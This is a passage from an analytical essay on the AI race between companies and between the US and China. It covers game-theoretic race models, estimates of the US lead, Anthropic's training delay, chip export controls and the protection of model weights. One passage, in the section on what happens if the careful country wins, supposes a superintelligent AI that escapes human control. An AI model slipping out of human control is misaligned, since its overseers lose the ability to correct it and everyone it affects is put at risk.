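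Executives have described their situation in a similar way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined in, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Such statements are easy to make, but they are more consistent with distrust among competitors than with indifference to risk.

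Fudenberg and Koh's conclusions about transparency seem to differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues because the two models deal with different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader who learns that a rival is close behind can become less careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, learning promptly that a rival is still keeping to an agreed pace removes a reason to race. A public ranking of AI models mostly shows how close rivals are, while an inspector inside a laboratory can confirm that it is keeping to the agreed pace.

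### How much do rivals speed each other up?

Gan (2026) tries to quantify the harm from racing in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers three AI laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable.

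The danger at any moment is:

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly danger from having a system of a given capability in use, and k × v is the danger from training stronger systems whose properties nobody yet knows, where v is the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the starting rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of λ over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so it is 75% when H is 1.39.

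Slower development means longer exposure to each level of capability, but also more safety knowledge by the time the next level arrives. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, the extra knowledge reduces the danger by more than the longer exposure increases it. Each laboratory still has to decide how large the net reduction must be to justify waiting another month.

When a common rule delays all three laboratories together, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers H by at least 0.0025, which covers the cost of receiving the profits later. A laboratory acting alone counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and this hazard externality raises the required reduction by 0.005. The laboratory also competes for a commercial prize, and because a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5, the competition raises the required reduction by another 0.075. A racing laboratory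 therefore accepts a month's delay only if it lowers H by about 0.083, roughly 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
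| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

If the common rule also required every laboratory to use 25% of its compute for safety research instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose that speed. The model can therefore estimate what a common rule would change if laboratories took 18 months, but it cannot show that they will.

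The unlimited rule would also nearly halt capability research. The takeoff still ends within six years because each laboratory's compute keeps doubling every six months, reaching almost 3,000 times its starting level. It seems unlikely that anyone would keep paying for those chips while the models barely improved. The version with a 12-month limit is more believable, but its benefit is much smaller.

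The contest's share of the difference in catastrophe probability depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference, but if the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average is 65%, but it drops to 44% when the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. When that risk is below about 12%, the contest isn't needed to explain the assumed speed, because impatience and the externality alone would lead laboratories to exceed it. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume such a fast takeoff.

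One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement from the common rule. Gan presents this as a weak effect, and it is weak compared with a binding rule. But 18 percentage points would be a large reduction from one company's decision, if the assumptions were right.

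The model's result is similar for the White House Accord and its promised audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so it leaves each company's incentive to race unchanged. In the model, if the audits led every laboratory to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the laboratories would also speed up the race by increasing capability research from 50% to 75%, but the probability of catastrophe would still fall substantially, to 54%. The model probably understates the benefit of a good audit because it leaves out problems that auditors might catch directly, such as a missing safeguard.

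Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its capability findings at once, because nobody could get ahead. Few companies would agree to this, and foreign rivals could read the findings too.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a related result with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. This can be rational if each firm expects another to take the gamble anyway. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that threshold.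 In their model, mergers can therefore make AI safer, which poses a difficulty for competition authorities.

### Do people play the race this way?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of these ideas on people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

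Whoever was ahead at the end won a £2 prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the probability of losing everything had a ceiling of 90% rather than 60%, and that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. In the regressions, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both ceilings. They did so 64% of the time under a 10% ceiling, which the researchers added later.

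The more interesting findings came from exploratory analyses, which researchers design after seeing the data, making them more likely to turn up patterns by chance. In the main regressions, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. In the type of analysis the researchers had originally planned, the odds were only about a third higher, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

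The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. In the fullest regression, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had just played Safe (p = 0.048). When Fernández Domingos and Han left out each player's first-round choice, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.113). In a simpler regression, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because playing Unsafe puts a player ahead.

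The experiment supports the idea that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, as the states do in the 30% game. It provides little evidence about the hazard externality, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have played without one.

### Do states behave like the firms in these models?

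Gan, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh all model firms, though the last two think their results might apply to the United States and China. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models states directly. Standard investment theory predicts that great uncertainty makes investors wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race to act first. The explanation is plausible, but Tan's model was built to reproduce this pattern, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

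Some differences between states and firms favor caution, while others discourage it. A firm can lose no more than its own value, whereas a government should also count the deaths of its citizens. In the first game, if each state loses more than 205 in a disaster on top of the lost prize, about twice the value of the prize, being careful becomes the best choice whatever the rival does.

The threat of disaster deters leaders from racing only if they believe in the danger. If officials think that going fast alone raises the risk from 5% to 6% rather than to 15%, the extra loss from a disaster would have to exceed 2,770 before they stopped wanting to race against a careful rival. Governments may also fear defeat more than companies do. A firm that loses a race can merge or change its business, but a state may fear for its independence, which corresponds to very high enmity (e) in Armstrong and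 colleagues' model.

The missile race of the late 1950s shows how a state can respond to a gap that does not exist. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 long-range missiles by about 1962. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about mass-producing missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of the first spy satellites, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the United States turned out to be ahead. A similar alarm about Soviet bombers had proved false a few years earlier.

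The correction did not end the build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. That year the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the country had built a larger force than it needed because it could not be sure what the Soviet Union was planning. The real gap, which was in America's favour, worried Soviet leaders. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to narrow it, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States.

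This fits the models' account of suspicion, but it is stronger evidence that fear increases weapons production than that it reduces caution. The US Air Force did take risks to save time. It built Atlas missiles and their bases while it was still testing them, and three of the missiles exploded in their silos at one New Mexico base in 1963 and 1964. But it had adopted that approach before the missile-gap alarm, so the false estimate cannot fully explain the risks it took.

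President Eisenhower had doubted the gap, partly because secret flights by U-2 spy planes had found no sign of a large Soviet force. He could not cite this evidence publicly without revealing the flights. Governments today can measure part of the AI gap more easily, since anyone can test a model that a foreign company has released. They know much less about the company's unreleased models, so they could again believe in a gap that does not exist.

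## Does a technological lead buy time for safety?

If a close rival makes a state careless, one remedy is to get further ahead. A country with a long lead, measured as the time a rival would need to reach its present capability, could test its models thoroughly or slow down for a while and still stay ahead. Formal race models give this idea some support. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader who knows that everyone else is far behind takes full precautions. In practice, the lead has to be long enough for such precautions, and the leader has to be willing to let it shrink while taking them.

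### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* argues that a close race makes companies and governments less careful, and that it matters who leads. The Chinese government already uses AI for censorship and surveillance, and by 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results.

In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, the United States tightens its controls on chips, stops Chinese companies from copying American models and speeds up its use of AI. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, which gives democracies time to write the rules and a stronger position in safety talks with Beijing. In the scenario it fears, the United States does little. Chinese models stay a few months behind, but China adopts them faster at home and sells cheap, adequate systems abroad.

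Anthropic gives no probabilities for either scenario. In the hopeful one, the American lead is still growing in 2028, so nobody has used it to slow development. The time gained goes into making rules. Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly (Amodei, 2026).

The company also has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and most of the policies it recommends would hold those competitors back. It raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check other people's estimates of the lead.

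### How far ahead is the United States?

The clearest way to measure the lead is to find out when an American model first reached a Chinese model's test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights became public. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

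Other estimates are longer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 with American models on nine tests in five fields, including two tests whose questions the developers could not have seen. Two other estimates cover only hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, examines the Chinese model GLM-5.3, and the UK AI Security Institute gave its own estimate in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Amodei gave a figure without a method, which StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

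| Estimate | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the best American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, undated | GLM-5.3 and the best closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | American and Chinese models in general | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
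| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models, many tests | 93 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test, because a model can write answers that people like and still be poor at breaking into computers. In July, Kimi K3 placed above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of text models, and *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model by then. A week later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 had scored 32.2% in a British and American hacking test, against an average of 76.2% for top American models.

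Changing a test can also change the ranking. In late October the testing firm Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions to its main index. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth on the old version to 12th on the new one, with 47 points against the leader's 65, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese entrepreneur's commentary. 祁 thinks the new version is fairer because it tests the long, difficult work that people now want from AI.

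Some estimates measure the gap in performance rather than months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap in October at about 3%, the lowest on record. Closing a gap of 3% could take weeks or years, depending on how hard the last few points are to gain. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP, says that on another index the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. Whether the gap appears to be closing or widening therefore depends on which dates are compared.

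All these figures leave out unreleased models, as Raschka points out, so the lead in the most advanced work could be longer or shorter than any of them.

The gap in compute looks far larger. According to a forecast that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Chinese developers also train models on smuggled American chips and in rented data centres in Southeast Asia, which helps explain how they stay within months of the frontier.

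Adoption is hardest to compare. Using data from its own products, adjusted for their market share, Microsoft estimated that about 28% of working-age Americans and 16% of working-age Chinese used generative AI in the second half of 2025. China's official internet agency counted 515 million users by June 2025, more than a third of the population. America is well ahead on Microsoft's figures but probably behind if the Chinese count is right. Neither figure measures how much useful work people do with AI.

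The hacking estimates are probably more useful for the safety argument than a general ranking, because they measure a skill that makes a rival dangerous. They suggest a lead of roughly half a year.

### How much time does a lead buy?

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and both countries are improving their models at the same speed. If the Americans halve their pace, China gains half a month on them every month and catches up after 12 months. By then the Americans have done six months' worth of development in 12 months, which gives them six extra months for safety work. If the Americans stop altogether, China catches up after six months, so they still gain only six months for safety work.

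However much the leader slows down, the total extra time it gains before its rival catches up equals its lead. If the lead is L months and the leader slows to a fraction p of its old pace, a rival moving at that old pace catches up after L/(1 − p) months. The leader falls behind its old schedule by (1 − p) months for each month that passes, so the total gain is (1 − p) × L/(1 − p) = L months. A gentler slowdown spreads this gain over a longer period.

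A lead can give more time than its own length if the follower depends on the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask what the gap would be if America slowed down. They separate China's homegrown progress, which comes from its own chips, data and researchers, from progress that depends on the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage or the use of American models in research. If only a share *a* of China's progress is homegrown and the rest slows in step with the Americans, a lead of *L* gives *L/a* of extra time.

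| American pace | China catches up, all progress homegrown | Extra time | China catches up, half homegrown | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of normal | 60 months | 6 months | 120 months | 12 months |
| 50% of normal | 12 months | 6 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Complete stop | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |

The figures in the right-hand columns are optimistic, because a follower can keep learning from the leader's existing models until it catches up. Nobody knows how much of the follower's progress is homegrown. Even SCSP, which is alarmed about copying, accepts that test scores can't distinguish Chinese engineering from copied work.

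The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast safety research moves. Under Gan's assumptions, an extra six months of safety research at the starting rate would cut all later danger by about 40%. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is more time than today's lead could provide, but close to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. If so, even the lead in Anthropic's hopeful scenario is too short, and the United States would need China to slow down as well.

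Extra months for safety work are more useful once researchers can study the systems they are worried about, which is a reason to save the lead until then. But a country that waits for exactly the right moment may miss it, or may lose its lead to theft first.

### A six-week delay that postpones danger by two or three days

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic put a small version of this idea into practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced several voluntary steps, including delaying the company's next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, will start in January instead of November. The delay is meant to let the company protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted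 the decision.

Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay applies to one training run, so Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better training methods, with help from the models they already have, and use what they learn when the run starts. Losing two or three days in 42 is like running at about 94% of normal speed for six weeks. Stopping all capability research for the same period would postpone dangerous capabilities by much closer to the full six weeks.

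This estimate measures only the delay to capabilities. Better security could be worth more than the estimate suggests, because a rival that stole the model weights would close the gap at once.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day one. A waiting period has a larger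 effect than the training delay because it applies again to each new model. The effect is still fairly small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that it is hard to put into words. Amodei described six weeks as very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They can both be right, because six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company with OpenAI and Google close behind it, but the American frontier hardly slows if those two keep going. A single company therefore cannot use the country's lead to gain time for safety on its own.

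### Do leaders ever slow down?

A technological lead can help safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The American companies among their employers were already several months ahead of China, so a lead of that size had clearly not removed the pressure.

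In reply, Anthropic cites its own record. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. He also argues that a leader can raise industry standards because competitors copy whatever attracts good staff and customers, though he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Even a worried company may have a reason not to stop. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley supposes that the company sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The reasoning holds if the numbers are right, but every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

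A leading country could also use its advantage to bargain over safety. Anthropic thinks that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed while America is far ahead. The history of nuclear weapons gives this view little support. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused to give up its own programme first. The two countries agreed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. A trailing country may well suspect that an agreement would keep it behind.

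### Does chasing a lead provoke the rival?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an American sprint to superintelligence could provoke China into racing too. In their judgement, China does not appear bent on doing so now. President Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, and in 2024 an official commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. If China did race, America might lose, or the fear of losing might lead to war. The danger of war is greater with AI than it was with missiles, because AI is much harder to count, so two governments could each believe that they were stronger.

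The lead also buys less time if a rival works faster to close the gap. Suppose China works 50% faster than before. A six-month American lead then buys four months if the Americans stop, and three if they halve their pace.

Supporters of a lead reply that China is already competing hard. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into chips and AI, and to the Chinese military's plans for using AI in war. This evidence shows a strong interest in AI, but not a rush to build superintelligence. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. It expects a lasting contest over models, adoption, exports and political stability.

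Chinese accounts of the gap differ. China Daily described a growing number of Chinese developers catching up with America, while 祁 wrote two months later that the Americans had pulled away again. 祁 credits Chinese engineers for getting so close with fewer chips, but thinks American companies are now making their models harder to learn from. That forces followers to rely on their own chips, data and methods, just as AI begins to speed up research for whoever has the best models.

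Others doubt American motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, only days after reportedly filing to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The company has also asked for tighter limits on Chinese chips, so readers in Beijing have some reason to be suspicious of its call for a global slowdown.

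### Does a better model make a country stronger?

A country can have the best models and gain little power from them. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, points out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. An AI might quickly design a better missile defence, but factories would need years to build it, and rivals would use that time to find a way around it. Spies could also steal the design. Anthropic concedes part of this when it warns that China could make up for having weaker models by deploying them faster.

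Software is the main exception. Mythos quickly helped secure the Firefox browser, and a state that had such a model first could use it just as quickly to break into foreign networks. A lead of a few months therefore matters a good deal in hacking and much less in shipbuilding.

### What if the careful country wins?

Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the newest danger of a race, and it doesn't depend on who wins. If nobody knows how to control an AI far more intelligent than people, a democracy that builds one has no protection from it. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risk very small. Lifland disagrees and would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, research would resume as slowly as competition allowed. That plan still needs a lead in case a rival refuses to agree.

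The winner could also abuse its position. Anthropic warns that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. It could do the same for an elected government that wanted to stay in power, or for a company whose models the government relied on. Democracies have courts, elections and a free press to prevent such abuse, which is a fair reason to prefer that they lead. But those checks work slowly, and a government that believes it is in a race will be tempted to weaken them.

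## Can governments slow down less careful rivals?

A country can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival. The United States tries this mainly by limiting China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Governments can protect models from theft and copying, and one well-known proposal relies on threats of sabotage. None of these measures depends on how careful the rival is. A Chinese company that tests its models thoroughly gets no more chips than one that doesn't, so the controls give it no extra reason to test.

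### How chip controls work

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most powerful AI chips to China. The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-centre chip generally needs a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Some weaker chips also need one if their performance is high for their area.

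Chipmakers can tell from a published threshold what they can still sell. The 2022 rules were based partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, which Allen's *Written Testimony* describes as a degraded H100 for the Chinese market. It calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly. After the United States closed that loophole in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20. Its total processing performance (TPP) is only about 2,400, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models.

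Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to stop China from making its own replacements for restricted chips. Companies in the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value of this equipment, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. The most important machine prints very fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it, and the Netherlands has kept it out of China since 2019. Partly for this reason, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, is stuck at a manufacturing process that its Taiwanese competitor TSMC introduced in 2018. But China still buys enormous amounts of less advanced equipment from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers, according to Feith (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. Feith, a former Trump administration official who supports tighter controls, considers this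 the most important gap in the controls.

American policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to most of the world. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) put the cap at 790 million TPP per country over three years, or about 50,000 H100s, for countries as different as Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. In April 2025 it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, then allowed them in July. In December it approved the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

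The US government eventually cleared ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle to sales. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that each company could buy up to 100,000 of the chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping them without explanation.

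### Smuggling and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the low end roughly matches what court documents and investigative reporting already show.

Trade records provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because countries often record the same trade differently. In March 2026, American prosecutors also charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted chips through Malaysia.

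Chinese companies can also rent chips without importing them. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained leading models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* (Tom's Hardware). Until November 2026 American rules did little to stop this, because they mostly depended on where a chip was and who owned it. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau then issued a rule meant to limit remote access in the same way as shipments (BIS, 2026).

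Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes a US rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply chips that they know will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China. That is about 760 H100s, a small fraction of what a frontier training run needs. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from unconnected providers, which would suit everyday use better than training a large model. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

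The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies there. This makes smuggling harder and gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Controls aimed at one country can therefore also restrict a cautious one.

Congress may write some of these limits into law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three of the four main proposals and that Congress was likely to pass the bill within days.

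| Bill | What it would do | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months | In the House's final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require exported chips to have some means of detecting diversion | In the House's final defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Push allies to match American equipment controls, and extend US authority over some foreign products that use American technology | In the House's final defence bill |
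| Remote Access Security Act | Give the government clear authority to control cloud access to restricted chips | Passed the House earlier, but not one of the three export bills in the defence bill |

Timing a chip's reply to a signal from a trusted server can help detect diversion. A chip in Shenzhen could not reply to a server in Singapore in less than about 17 milliseconds, because no signal travels faster than light. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is nearby, though a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. The Chip Security Act would also accept physical audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March committee version called for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so smugglers would have time to hide what they had done. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and officials could address it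 when they write the detailed rules.

### Do the controls hold China back or spur it on?

Production figures suggest that the controls hold China back. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026, and says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. The American Action Forum says US companies account for 96% of the world's AI computing capacity, but that figure is less useful here because it counts chips by who designed them, and many Nvidia chips are in China.

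Chinese executives also blame the controls. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough in the next three to five years at less than 20%, according to Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026). Executives have a reason to exaggerate, though. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) quoted an analyst who suggested they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips.

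A computing shortage is harder to dismiss when companies turn away paying customers. Caixin Global's *Computing shortage forces Chinese AI firms to ration services* (2026) reports that Zhipu cut sales of its coding plan to 20% of their earlier level in January and later gave refunds. ByteDance also limited use of its Doubao model. American companies have restricted heavy users too, so export controls are probably only part of the reason for the Chinese limits.

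Critics reply that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient and guaranteed Huawei the business of customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. DeepSeek became their main example when it said that training one of its models on H800s had cost only $5.576 million. Allen notes that the figure covered only the final run and left out hundreds of earlier experiments. DeepSeek also published many of its methods, so American companies with far more chips can use them too. Efficiency gains that spread this way reduce the cost of AI for everyone but don't close the gap between Chinese and American companies.

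The argument that controls pushed China to develop its own chips is stronger. In February 2025 Huawei's founder told President Xi Jinping that he had become less worried about China's lack of advanced chips, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. James reported that by August 2026 domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market. Feith answers that China would have pursued its own chips anyway, since it came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable controls. Those examples show that Beijing did not need controls to want independence, but the controls may still have made it try harder.

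The dispute over the H200 comes close to a test of whether chip controls have much effect. Chinese companies wanted many H200s once they could buy them, which suggests that the controls had been limiting them. Around 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing would not let most of them in. Epoch AI's estimates imply that their computing power equals about 30% of China's total AI computing power at the end of 2025. Beijing kept them out even though Chinese companies were short of chips, so easing American controls did not make the government abandon its plans for domestic chips. It is unclear from this dispute whether the earlier controls had made those plans more urgent.

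Tracking Chinese chips over several years would provide better evidence. If controls mainly slow China, its best chips should keep falling further behind Nvidia's, and its factories should struggle most at the steps that need restricted machines. If controls mainly spur China's progress, it should speed up at those steps more than in parts of the chip industry that the controls don't cover. The evidence so far suggests that controls will mainly slow China over the next few years, but over a decade they could still mainly spur its progress. A country that wants only a short period for safety work may reasonably accept that risk.

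The American Action Forum notes that Western export controls during the Cold War delayed the Soviet bloc's acquisition of technology but did not prevent it.

### Protecting models from theft and copying

Chip controls matter less if a spy steals a model's weights, because running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. The spy could be an employee. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI supercomputers while working with Chinese firms. Those files covered infrastructure, not model weights.

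The best-known advice is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It sets out five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable states. It recommends that developers keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, screen staff and hire outsiders to test the defences. Nevo and colleagues thought no company could yet reach the highest level, which would need help from intelligence agencies.

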